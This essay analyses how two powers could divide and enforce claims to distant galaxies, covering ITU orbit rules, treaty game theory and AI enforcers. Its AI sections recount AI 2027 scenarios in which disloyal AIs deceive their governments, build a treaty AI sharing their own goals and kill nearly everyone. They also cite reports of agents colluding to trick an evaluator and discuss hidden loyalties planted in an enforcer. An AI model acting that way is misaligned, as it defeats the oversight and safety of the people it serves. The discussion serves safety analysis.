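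The ITU responded to such "paper satellites" with fees and deadlines. According to Space Intel Report, in July 2026 it refused to give Australia more time to deploy the Optus 11 satellite, on the grounds that buying an untested design was a known risk. Deadlines discourage speculation, but they also give everyone a reason to hurry. If claims to galaxies lapsed unless their owners launched within a set time, the race that the division was meant to prevent would restart.

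Small countries can still lend their filing rights to richer ones. At a 2026 ITU Council meeting, one member said that developing countries often use their free filings to help developed countries, much as Nauru and Tonga sponsored a Canadian company's seabed exploration.

### A reserved place for every country

In 1976 eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador, Kenya and Indonesia, claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory in the Bogotá Declaration. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and so is not part of outer space, where states may not claim territory. The countries that owned satellites rejected this, and the eight could not keep satellites out. But they and other developing countries had votes in the ITU, where they pressed for reserved positions.

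In 1988, an ITU conference gave each member country an allotment in certain frequency bands. Each allotment consists of an orbital position, 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction and the right to serve the country's own territory. The aim under the ITU's rules is to "guarantee in practice" fair access for all countries. A country keeps its allotment even if it launches nothing, as it would keep a galaxy assigned to it under an advance division.

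Very few countries have used their allotments. ITU (2023) lists about 230 in each of two frequency ranges. Governments had converted nine in the lower range and 15 in the higher one into working assignments. France, which holds several allotments for its overseas territories, accounted for 11 of these 24, and no African government had converted any. A satellite that serves one small country rarely pays for itself. The plan also assumes ground antennas up to 5.5 metres across, much larger than the dishes most users now want.

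Other countries can add satellites in the reserved bands, and interference from them has made some reservations less useful. The problem was worst in a parallel plan for television satellites. If a government failed to object in time to a new satellite that would interfere with its reserved place, the ITU could treat its silence as consent. In 2000 Uganda's place had at least 3.6 decibels more protection from interference than it needed. By 2023 it fell short by up to 22 decibels, so interference could reach about 170 times the planned limit. Uganda had a legal claim throughout, but it was losing value before Uganda had used it. Someone with a claim to a distant galaxy would find it even harder to notice an intrusion and object.

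The ITU has repaired much of this damage. According to ITU's *Reports called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), a 2023 conference gave 40 countries, including Uganda, better positions to replace their degraded ones. This was possible because unused positions remained. The conference also required newcomers to get explicit consent before causing interference above a set tolerance. But in March 2025 seven members still had no allotment under the 1988 plan, mostly because they joined the ITU after 1988, and the growing number of satellites makes it harder to fit them in.

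Nearly every country belongs to the ITU, and operators notice most breaches quickly because their own signals suffer. The ITU can't fine anyone, but the system works largely because an operator that jams its neighbours can expect interference in return. Owners of separate galaxies would not depend on one another in this way.

Cheaper launches have since let companies put thousands of satellites into much lower orbits, where no plan reserves anything for latecomers and the order of filing matters again.

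## Using AI to make the agreement credible before launch

Once a power has launched its probes, it needs nothing from its rivals, so A's and B's reasons to keep their agreement must be in place before launch. Each wants a credible commitment from the other, meaning a promise it can rely on because the other will still have an interest in keeping it or can no longer break it. AI might make such a commitment possible by detecting cheating, by letting each side inspect how the other's machines make decisions, or by carrying out the treaty itself.

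### When complying pays

Suppose a party's agreed share of the reachable universe is s. A secret early launch would bring it t if it succeeded and leave it with r if the rival stopped it. If q is the chance that the rival stops it, cheating is worth (1 − q)t + qr on average. A party that values every galaxy equally therefore complies if

s ≥ (1 − q)t + qr

which means that q must be at least (t − s)/(t − r). If A's share is 0.6, a successful launch would bring 0.95 and a failed one would leave 0.1, then q must be at least 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. Other numbers change the requirement a good deal:

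| Case | s | t | r | Lowest q that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faces a heavy penalty | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| B faces the same penalty | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| A keeps half the universe even if stopped | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| A faces no penalty | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1 |
| An early launch wins A less | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

B has the smaller share, so it gains more by cheating and needs closer watching. Weak penalties are the bigger problem. A treaty can set a penalty that cuts a cheat's share to a tenth, but if A cheats, B has to enforce it, perhaps by fighting. If A expects B to settle for a warning, it expects to keep its 0.6 share even if caught, so only certain interception would deter it.

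Secrecy and speed both lower q, because B has to notice the launch and then act in time. If B has an 80% chance of noticing but can intervene only half the time, q is 0.4, just too low. If inspectors make surprise visits to each site once every 30 days on average, they have a 39% chance of catching preparations that take 15 days, but only a 10% chance of catching those that take three. A campaign to reach every galaxy would need enormous collectors around the Sun, which B could see. A single one-kilogram probe would be much easier to hide. Accelerating it to 99% of light speed takes about as much energy as the world now uses in eight hours, ignoring braking and losses, and a power with collectors in space could easily spare that much energy.

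If A is cautious, a lower q is enough to make it comply. With the square-root preferences described earlier, A would comply in the first case at a q of 0.30. Fear of B raises the q required. If A sees a 20% chance that B will launch first and leave A with 0.05, complying is worth only 0.49 to A, and q has to rise to 0.54. Good monitoring of B therefore also makes A more likely to comply.

### What inspectors could catch

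Designing probes and self-copying factories will take a great deal of AI research, which requires chips, so inspectors who track chips might catch a cheat long before it had anything to launch. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips through power use and sales records. Each country would move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

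If research speed is proportional to computing power, a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than 60 years to do what the open projects do in one year. The open projects keep this lead only while they run. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI 2027* that if both countries switched off their chips, the long-run advantage would go to whichever country was better at smuggling and spying.

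The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would stay hidden and move fast enough to win. A reader of its blog quoted that passage and objected that China might want to slow America down for its own sake, and would then gain by signing and running a covert project even if the project failed. This is a good objection. If it is right, r could be as large as s, and a 90% chance of failure would then deter nobody unless discovery also brought a real penalty.

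An AI inspector could examine a secret base and report only whether it held an illegal launcher. The host could then erase the AI, whereas a human inspector would remember where the base was. This could let B prove that it had a hidden fleet without revealing the fleet's location. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and neither would trust one that the other had built.

### Programs that read each other

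One way around this is to let each side's AI read the other's decision rule. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and the programs can read each other's text before they decide. The players are in a program equilibrium if neither could do better by submitting a different program.

Suppose A and B get 0.6 and 0.4 if both wait, and 0.48 and 0.32 if both race, as in the earlier bargaining example. If only one launches, it gets 0.95 and the other gets 0.05. Without programs, each does better by launching, whatever the other does. Now suppose both hand in the same short program, which waits if the other program is identical to it and launches otherwise. The programs match, so both wait. If A hands in anything else, B's program launches and A gets at most 0.48 instead of 0.6. If B hands in anything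 else, it likewise gets at most 0.32 instead of 0.4, so neither has a reason to switch.

Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this example those minimums are 0.48 and 0.32, which also set the limits of the bargaining range. Programs could therefore hold A and B to any split in the range, but the parties would still have to agree on one.

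Requiring identical text is fragile, because a stray comma in B's copy would start a race. Researchers have since found sturdier rules. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if each can search through long enough proofs, even though they seem likely to wait forever for each other's proof.

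Another kind of program simulates its opponent and responds to what the simulation does. Because the opponent may be simulating it in turn, each program has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation, which eventually ends the chain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this works even against programs that are hard to interpret. The simple version breaks down with three players, because each simulation starts nearly two more on average. A third launching power would therefore require a more complicated program.

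*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the idea to players with secrets. Each player's program also determines what to reveal, based on the other player's program. In principle, B's program could disclose a hidden fleet only to a program that would use that information solely to set a fair split.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts work on a similar principle, because each side's promise to perform depends on the other's. But courts usually enforce contracts, and in program equilibrium a computer runs the same programs the players submit. In a launch agreement, B could publish a peaceful program and connect its launchers to a different one, so A would still need inspectors at the launchers.

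The programs in these proofs are also only a few lines long, whereas a modern AI's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret as a rule. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied partial transparency, in which each program has only a belief about what its opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible and made cooperation more likely to spread. This is encouraging for A and B, though the result comes from simple games, not superintelligent negotiators.

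### A jointly built AI that carries out the treaty

The parties could replace their AIs with one they build together, instead of reading each other's. The best-known version of this idea is in *AI 2027*, a story with two endings that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 as a forecast, not a recommendation. The project calls much of the story guesswork. It can show how a jointly built AI might work or fail, but it isn't evidence that one would work.

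In the ending where America slows down to make its AI safe, the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly approaches the American one, Safer-4, in July 2028. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and wants resources for its own research. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets property rights to "most of the resources in space", and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't give an exact split, but they write that DeepCent-2 would let America overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more.

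The two AIs don't trust each other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty. That duty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. They do this at the same pace, starting with the most important chips, so that neither gains an advantage by backing out halfway. If one side breaks the treaty when 30% of its chips are new, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

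A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), reaches a similar deal among three AIs. Elara-3 serves the United States. Agent-4 has escaped from an American company, and Deep-2 belongs to China in name only. The two disloyal AIs have gained control of weapons in many countries and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. They settle on these shares:

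| AI | Whose interests it serves | Share of space | Galaxies, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | Its own | 50% | 10 billion |
| Agent-4 | Its own | 25% | 5 billion |
| Elara-3 | The United States and its allies | 25% | 5 billion |

The split is surprisingly generous to the weaker side. Shortly before the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%. If Elara-3 valued every galaxy equally and had a 90% chance of winning a war, it should accept a quarter of the galaxies only if war would destroy at least 72% of the prize. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts because it hates the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small certain share to the risk of losing everything. That is possible, but it also means that an AI that shares human values could be easy to extort.

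In the second scenario, Consensus-1 again enforces the agreement, and making enough chips for it takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Once they have fitted the servers with tamper-resistant monitors, they restore the connections and gradually bring the data centres back. The author borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after discarding two other endings, one without it and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, so the second scenario adds little independent support for this kind of enforcement. The author also thinks the agreement might well have collapsed, and let it hold partly because that story was easier to write.

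### Whether either side could check its goals

*AI 2027* argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence with a written specification can also align it with a treaty. That is probably right, but nobody can yet align one with a specification. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that a company can write down the goals it wants and train an AI on them, but can't check whether the training worked.

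Rivals would find it even harder to check each other's models. In the story, American diplomats warn China that DeepCent-2 is disloyal and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights, the numbers that make up the model. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that China can run itself. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes, but by then it may have been in charge of the data centres' security for some time. China would have reason to refuse the first offer even if it didn't suspect a trick, because anyone who can read all of a model's weights can copy it.

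Both sides could tolerate some uncertainty about the joint AI. Suppose there is a chance g that it serves neither side and leaves both with nothing. A's agreed share is then worth 0.6(1 − g), which is more than the 0.48 from racing as long as g is below 0.2. The limit is the same for B. If racing would waste only a thousandth of the universe, however, they could accept no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of this. Racing would also put powerful AIs in charge, perhaps with less testing, and any danger from those AIs would make the joint one more attractive.

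The other ending of *AI 2027* shows what g stands for. Both countries' AIs are disloyal. They design Consensus-1 to share their own goals, but present it as a machine that wants America and China to flourish. The two governments celebrate peace and inspect each other's chip replacement, which goes as planned. The inspections ensure that both sides install the same AI, but not that it is the AI they wanted. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone.

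Openness between AIs could make this worse. Duclaux and colleagues consider cooperation a danger because AIs that are supposed to check each other may collude instead. They cite 2026 reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. If A's and B's inspectors can read each other well enough to keep a treaty, they may also be able to hide information from A and B. The parties could limit what the inspectors learn about each other, but that would also weaken the cooperation they want.

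### Hidden copies and built-in loyalties

Each side could keep copies of its old AI in a hidden data centre. *AI 2027* accepts this and relies on the new AI to find them, since most of a country's own infrastructure would be required to hunt down treaty breakers. This argument is fairly strong against a cheat that wants to seize power on Earth, because a small hidden project would have to defeat everyone else. It is much weaker against a cheat that wants to launch, because a hidden AI with one working launcher only needs a few hours before the others find it.

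The builders could also sabotage the joint AI by giving it a hidden loyalty to one side. The compliance condition applies here too. If discovery merely sends both sides back to a race, A still keeps 0.48 when B finds the sabotage. With t at 0.95, B's inspectors would need about a 74% chance of finding it. A superintelligence would have designed the sabotage to escape detection, so the inspectors would need an AI about as capable as the one that designed it. A party well behind in AI therefore couldn't safely build a treaty enforcer with the leader.

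### Racing to commit first

Even an AI that keeps its promises perfectly creates a new danger, because it can make threats as binding as its promises. In the bargaining example, A can get between 0.48 and 0.68. Suppose A's AI binds itself to launch unless A gets 0.68. B can do no better than accept the remaining 0.32, since racing would bring it the same. B's AI could do this to A first, by demanding 0.52. If neither does it, suppose they meet in the middle of the range. A's result comes first in each cell:

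| | B bargains | B commits to 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| **A bargains** | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| **A commits to 0.68** | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.48, 0.32, after a race |

Neither A nor B ever does worse by committing than by bargaining. If both commit, their demands add up to 1.20 and they race. With slightly smaller demands, each would lose something if both committed, so they might hold back, but each would still want to commit first. Instead of racing to launch, they would race to make the first unbreakable threat, which requires no rockets and might take a superintelligence less than a second.

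Tennenholtz's program protects a party that has already submitted it. If A knows that B's program launches in reply to anything except an exact copy, A gains nothing by issuing an ultimatum. But submitting the program is also an early commitment, and B could equally write one that requires a split in B's favour. A and B would do better to settle the split while people still run the negotiations, because human leaders are bad at binding themselves and can usually back down.

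### How far Washington and Beijing are from this

The United States and China share some of the fears that would make such an agreement attractive. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that both worry about autonomous systems their operators can't control. It also finds that governments are roughly converging on a threshold for giving models extra scrutiny, at about 10²⁶ calculations in training. But the two countries use different words for the danger, and their legal instruments are often incompatible.

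The United States and China are still working on terminology. Since 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, which have produced, among other things, three reports on terminology. The center calls on the two countries to develop and govern AI together. In July 2026, all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first session of a global dialogue on AI, and the next is due in May 2027. Brookings published its assessment of that summer's summits as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

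Some American analysts doubt that inspection could work at all. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and doesn't suit treaties that count and cap weapons. It also thinks China gains by slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up itself. The first objection is weaker against a treaty on launches, because inspectors can count chips and launchers even if they can't count AI. The second is the worry raised by the AI Futures Project's reader that a country might sign in order to cheat.

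Better inspection would also leave the two governments with disputes about power. The blogger Dave Friedman lists several in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, including who keeps the technological lead and who inspects sites with military links. He argues that Washington is least likely to make the concessions most likely to win China over, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Distant galaxies might be easier to concede, as Moorhouse suggested. China might accept an American lead in AI in return for a larger share of the universe, but only if it believed that America would still honour the division once that lead had grown.

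## Enforcing the division across light-years

Suppose the agreement holds until launch, and A and B each settle the galaxies they own. Long afterwards, a colony in one of A's galaxies seizes one of B's. Two powers on the same planet can deter such a breach with threats. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, the world deliberately enters "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which anyone who cheats risks losing their computers. Between galaxies, the same threat would take millions of years to carry out.

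### Why punishment comes too late

If B's nearest loyal galaxy is 10 million light years from the stolen one, news of the theft takes 10 million years to arrive. Neighbouring galaxies would typically be about that far apart if the 20 billion reachable galaxies were spread evenly, though many are closer together in clusters. A fleet travelling at 0.99 of the speed of light then needs another 10.1 million years to reach the stolen galaxy. Light from the fleet's departure arrives before the fleet does, so a thief with good telescopes gets a warning.

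| Distance to the theft | News arrives after | Fleet arrives after | Warning for the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 light years (Alpha Centauri) | 4.4 years | 8.8 years | 16 days |
| 26,000 light years (centre of the Milky Way) | 26,000 years | 52,000 years | 260 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 25,000 years |
| 10 million light years | 10 million years | 20.1 million years | 101,000 years |

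Many stars will burn for far longer than 20 million years, so punishment could still deter a patient thief if it were certain. But the thief has those 20 million years to turn a whole galaxy into defences. If defence dominance holds, B might have to use more resources to retake the galaxy than it would gain. B's neighbours would gain little by helping, and Forethought expects them to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defences.

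B couldn't punish a theft in most of the reachable universe with a fleet launched from Earth. The thief's probe has to travel out, the news has to come back, and B's fleet has to travel out before the expansion of space puts the galaxy out of reach. Even at the speed of light, there is time for all three trips only within a third of the radius of the reachable universe. That region contains about 740 million galaxies, or one in 27 of those that are reachable.

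Kevin Kohler, cited by Forethought, observes that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. A delay of ten million years is 40 million times as long. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that "jurisdiction begins to decay with distance" once facts can change before a reply arrives. It predicts that people will build rules into the systems each settlement depends on, because nobody can wait for a decision from Earth.

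### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* applies the same idea to whole star systems. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The proposal works as follows:

1. The parties agree on a short list of universal rules before anyone launches. Ideally they also wait until technology has nearly stopped improving, so that they know which dangers to guard against.
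2. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent enforcer, the nightwatchman.
3. In the new colony, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else. It watches the growth of industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
4. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, audits computers and other resources for forbidden activities.
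5. No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, and none may leave if it breaks the agreed limits on racing.
6. People in different star systems can ask their nightwatchmen to monitor and enforce a contract between them.
7. The nightwatchmen accept changes to the rules from legitimate authorities.
8. They may switch themselves off once the galaxies have lost contact with one another.

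The fifth step protects the division. A colony in A's galaxy can still build ships, but the nightwatchman stops any heading for B's territory, so B doesn't need to hear about them. The limits on racing could include a maximum speed. If every probe had to travel at exactly 0.99 of the speed of light, nobody could gain by burning up a star to go slightly faster.

Forethought also wants the nightwatchmen to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, which outsiders could not stop if the colony responsible were easy to defend, and any act that destroys everyone else, such as triggering vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a technologically mature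 civilisation could trigger vacuum decay on purpose.

Because of this second danger, Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and all of time, to be far below one. With up to 10²³ stars in reach, each nightwatchman would need a lifetime chance of failure far below one in 10²³. The division of territory could survive many more failures. If thieves took one galaxy in a million, the owners would lose 20,000 of their 20 billion galaxies.

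The contract service would allow trades that distance otherwise rules out. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some of his resources to "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. In return, Andy in Andromeda agrees to run digital copies of Earl. A computer running copies of Earl looks much the same from space as one producing hedonium, so Earl can't easily tell whether Andy is cheating. Even if Earl can detect cheating, Andy gets 2.5 million years of hedonium without doing his part before the news reaches Earth. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check Andy's computers and make him keep the bargain.

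Updates to the rules can reach only the galaxies that light leaving at the same time could still reach, so later updates would miss more and more of the colonies. Who may send updates is a separate problem, but distant colonies will in practice keep whatever rules they had when contact ended.

### Keeping the rules intact

Galaxies will keep losing contact with one another for about 150 billion years, so a nightwatchman that switches itself off when contact ends may have to work for that long. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that this is technologically feasible. It concludes that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

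The first part of the argument relies on ordinary digital error correction. Suppose a nightwatchman's programs and rules take up 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. It stores 21 copies, compares them every year and resets each bit to the value most copies hold. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during the year, an error survives only if at least 11 of the 21 copies of a bit flip in the same year. The chance of that is about 4 in 10⁶¹. Even with a nightwatchman at each of 10²³ stars for 150 billion years, the expected number of surviving errors is about five trillionths.

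Copying the rules to new probes adds little risk, because there would be only two or three generations of probes and each parent can compare the copy with the original before the new probe leaves. Replacing worn-out hardware would require far more copying. If hardware lasted a thousand years, each nightwatchman would have to move to new hardware 150 million times, checking itself each time.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. An explosion that destroys one storage site may also destroy the next, so the copies need to be far apart. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a large enough catastrophe or an intelligent opponent could still end such an institution. The colonists could be such opponents, and they live in the same star system as the machine that polices them.

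Defence dominance could work against the nightwatchman. If rebels can hold a fortified moon with few resources, the nightwatchman has to stop them before they fortify it, so it monitors industry from the start. It must also control its own sensors, because colonists who can't alter its rules might still send it fake images of an empty launch site.

Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, could rule out many programming errors. It works best for rules that engineers can state exactly, such as a ban on self-copying machines leaving the system without a nightwatchman aboard. A ban on torture is much harder to specify. According to the AI Futures Project's supplement, even an advanced superintelligence might need to think hard to work out where the boundaries lie.

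Perfect copying also doesn't guarantee that the nightwatchman will keep behaving the same way. A modern AI's goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, so engineers can't protect them separately while it learns, and learning about a new weapon might also change its goals. The builders could freeze the AI, but then it might not understand the weapon. They could also let it learn but regularly restart it from the stored original, which would limit any drift, but it would have to relearn many things. Finnveden and colleagues make a strong case that a goal can survive for an extremely long time once a machine has it. Giving the machine the right goal in the first place is the problem that A and B already faced with their joint AI.

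### One flaw in every copy

If all the nightwatchmen are identical, any error in the design is present in every one of them, and nobody can overpower them. Forethought suggests building them in very different ways, but admits that each additional design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and that flaws in different designs are independent:

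| Arrangement | Chance that all systems are flawed | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| 100 designs, each in 1% of systems | Practically zero | 63% |
| Three designs in every system, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Which of the first two arrangements is better depends on how much damage one rogue colony could do. If it could destroy the universe, a single design is much safer. If the worst it could do is steal some galaxies, 100 designs are better, because a flaw in one would affect only a small part of the universe.

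Putting three designs in every system appears to work better than both, but the designs' flaws would probably not be independent. The same few companies might build all three with similar methods and data, and superintelligences that watch one another closely may also learn to collude.

A reader of Forethought's article on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed testing inside the solar system first. Instead of receiving their whole share at once, people would get ten times their current resources, see what went wrong, and then get ten times more. The reader counted about seven further steps before people reached their share of the Sun's energy. Testing this way would reveal flaws that appear within decades or centuries, while people could still fix them, but not flaws that take a million years to appear.

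### Surveillance and misuse

A nightwatchman that can stop every launch needs a lot of information about what people are doing. Forethought thinks the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site, but hopes it could leave individuals alone. The inspection software could reveal only violations of the universal rules. Checks could also be lax for minor offences such as tax evasion and strict for attempts to destroy the universe.

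It may be difficult to keep the surveillance that narrow. At Earth's distance from the Sun, 13 square kilometres of solar panels collect enough energy in a year to accelerate a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light, ignoring losses and braking. A nightwatchman would have to watch sites as small as a large airport. Preventing suffering inside computers would be even more intrusive. Very different programs can look alike from outside, as the example of Earl and Andy shows, so the nightwatchman would have to examine what the computers were running.

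The builders could also misuse the system. Forethought wouldn't trust any current government with such power, because tools that find terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stick to a narrow job, and says it would probably oppose the whole proposal if they can't.

The stakes are higher for A and B than with an enforcer that operates only on Earth, because a nightwatchman secretly loyal to A could take over every galaxy B had settled. The two sides might try putting two nightwatchmen on each probe, one built by each side. If either machine could forbid a launch, A's machine could trap B's colonists and demand concessions. If forbidding a launch required both machines, A's machine could let A's colonists out to steal. A jointly built third machine could break ties, but then each side would again have to trust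 an AI it can't fully check.

### A probe without an enforcer

The system has to be in place before the first dangerous probe leaves. Forethought warns against sending the nightwatchmen later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them. Slow probes, and probes that can't copy themselves, pose no threat, so Forethought would let them travel without a nightwatchman. Nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be before it becomes dangerous.

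A single unauthorised probe would not necessarily ruin the division, though. Suppose it settles a star 10 light years away and builds a launch site there to send probes to other galaxies. Building the site would take about 40 years by Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate. If the owners send probes of the same speed to all their galaxies within 40 years of the unauthorised launch from Earth, they arrive first, because a direct trip from Earth is never longer than a trip by way of that star. The rogue group keeps its star and perhaps some of the Milky Way.

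This response would still take away the time the owners had agreed to spend thinking, because one cheat could force everyone to launch immediately with whatever nightwatchman was ready. The owners would also have to notice the probe, and a single small launch would be easy to hide. They could do little if the rogue colony wanted to trigger vacuum decay, because a wave travelling at the speed of light would give no warning.

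### Leaving each owner to defend its own galaxies

If defence dominance holds, A and B might not need nightwatchmen to protect their property, because their settled galaxies would be too hard to conquer. If all owners launched on the same day and at the same speed, nobody else's colonies could reach an empty galaxy before its owner, for the same reason that the rogue colony arrives second.

But one purpose of the division is to let owners wait. If B waits a million years while A launches at once, many of B's empty galaxies will be closer to A's colonies than to Earth. B could instead send caretakers, small probes that occupy its galaxies, defend them and do nothing else until B sends instructions. The launches would take few resources, and B could then think for a million years while losing contact with very few of its galaxies. A caretaker is a much simpler machine than a nightwatchman because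 it has no colonists to police. It would need good protection against forged instructions, however, since anyone who could imitate B could take the galaxy without a fight.

Caretakers seem the better choice for enforcing the division alone, because they need much less power over people. But they would not enforce contracts or prevent vacuum decay, and they would protect an owner who tortured people just as they would protect any other owner. A party worried mainly about how its rival will treat people would therefore have reason to insist on nightwatchmen.

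### Private enforcement

The economists Salter and Leeson (2014) argue in *Celestial Anarchy* that property in space could be secure without any government. They take the ban on national appropriation to mean that no state can enforce private property rights on celestial bodies. They argue that this does not threaten space commerce, because people on Earth have often created and enforced property rights privately where no government did.

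Salter later proposed a purely private legal system for space, according to Ground Based Space Matters' *Ordering the Cosmos* (2016). It relies on "the discipline of continuous dealings". A company that steals from a partner loses future business with that partner and with anyone else who hears about the theft, so companies have a financial reason to be honest even without a police force.

Private enforcement doesn't always keep the peace even over short distances. *Frontier justice*, an article from the law firm Wiley, describes feuds over uncertain land titles in frontier Texas. In January 1842 a local newspaper reported that land in Shelby County, once worth more than two dollars an acre, had fallen to ten cents because settlers were avoiding the area.

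Inside the solar system, companies would have more ways to pressure one another than Texan settlers did. According to The Space Review, stations would probably depend on insurance, docking rights and access keys that others can let expire. An uninsured ship might still fly, but its owner would struggle to find a dock or a lender.

Longer delays weaken this discipline. Suppose honest trade is worth 1 a year to a company, while cheating is worth 2 a year until its partner finds out and cuts it off. If the company values each year 1% less than the one before, cheating is worth more than honest trade only if it can continue for more than about 70 years. If the news and the response both travel at the speed of light, the company does better by staying honest with partners up to about 35 light years away. At 10 million light years, it could cheat for 20 million years, and it would stay honest only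 if it discounted the future by less than one part in 29 million a year.

A very patient AI might meet that condition, but it would also need to have trade it was afraid to lose. Shipping matter between galaxies takes enormous energy, so their owners would trade mostly in information and in promises like Andy's. A mature civilisation may have little left to learn from its neighbours. If it can gain 100 billion stars by seizing an empty galaxy, the prospect of losing its neighbours' trade is unlikely to stop it.

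## Protecting the division from renegotiation

Renegotiation means changing the division after the parties have agreed on it. A party that has grown much stronger than its rival can use it to make the rival sign over galaxies, without having to steal them. Sometimes both sides want the change, as when Charles I of Spain sold his claim to the Moluccas. Sometimes one side accepts a worse deal because the other threatens something even worse. Sometimes the text stays the same, but one party stops complying and the other tolerates it, as Spain did when Portuguese settlers moved west of the Tordesillas line.

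A and B want to allow only the changes that both of them welcome, but a signature given under threat looks the same as one given freely. For example, developing countries agreed to the 1994 rewrite of the seabed rules, but if they had refused, the countries able to mine would have stayed out of the treaty.

### When one side pulls ahead

Suppose that in the earlier bargaining example, where a race would waste 0.2, A and B agree to shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Racing is worth only 0.48 to A at first. Some years later, A's technology has improved so much that it expects to win 0.9 of what survives a race, up from 0.6. Racing is now worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to A, so A will demand at least that much or break the deal. B could expect only 0.08 from a race, so it would give A up to 0.92 to avoid one.

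The agreement can survive smaller changes. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to what it already has. A stays satisfied with 0.6 until it expects to win more than 0.75 in a race, and B stays satisfied with 0.4 until A expects to win less than 0.5. These margins exist only because a race wastes part of the universe. If a race wasted only a thousandth of it, A would become dissatisfied as soon as its expected share rose from 0.6 to 0.6007.

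If B can see the change coming, the danger starts before A has grown at all. A may sincerely promise to remain content with 0.6, but B knows that A will later be able to get more. When power shifts far and fast enough, Powell argues, the side that gains strength is certain to want to break its promise, so the side that is strong for now uses its power while it can. B can get 0.32 by racing today. The table compares that with what B would keep by waiting, on the generous assumption that A later takes no more than it needs to be satisfied:

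| Share A will later expect to win in a race | A's share after renegotiation | B's share after renegotiation | B's best move today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.60 (no change) | 0.40 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Wait |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 | Race |

In the last case, no choice of shares can prevent a race, because A will insist on 0.72 later and B needs 0.32 now, and these shares add up to 1.04, more than the whole. If a race wastes a fraction w, the parties can still avoid one when they foresee A's expected share rising by up to w/(1 − w), which is 0.25 here.

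A rising state can often reassure its neighbour by immediately handing over some of what they are dividing. Galaxies yield nothing before launch, so A would have to give B something else, such as money or computer chips. Giving B chips would also slow the shift in power.

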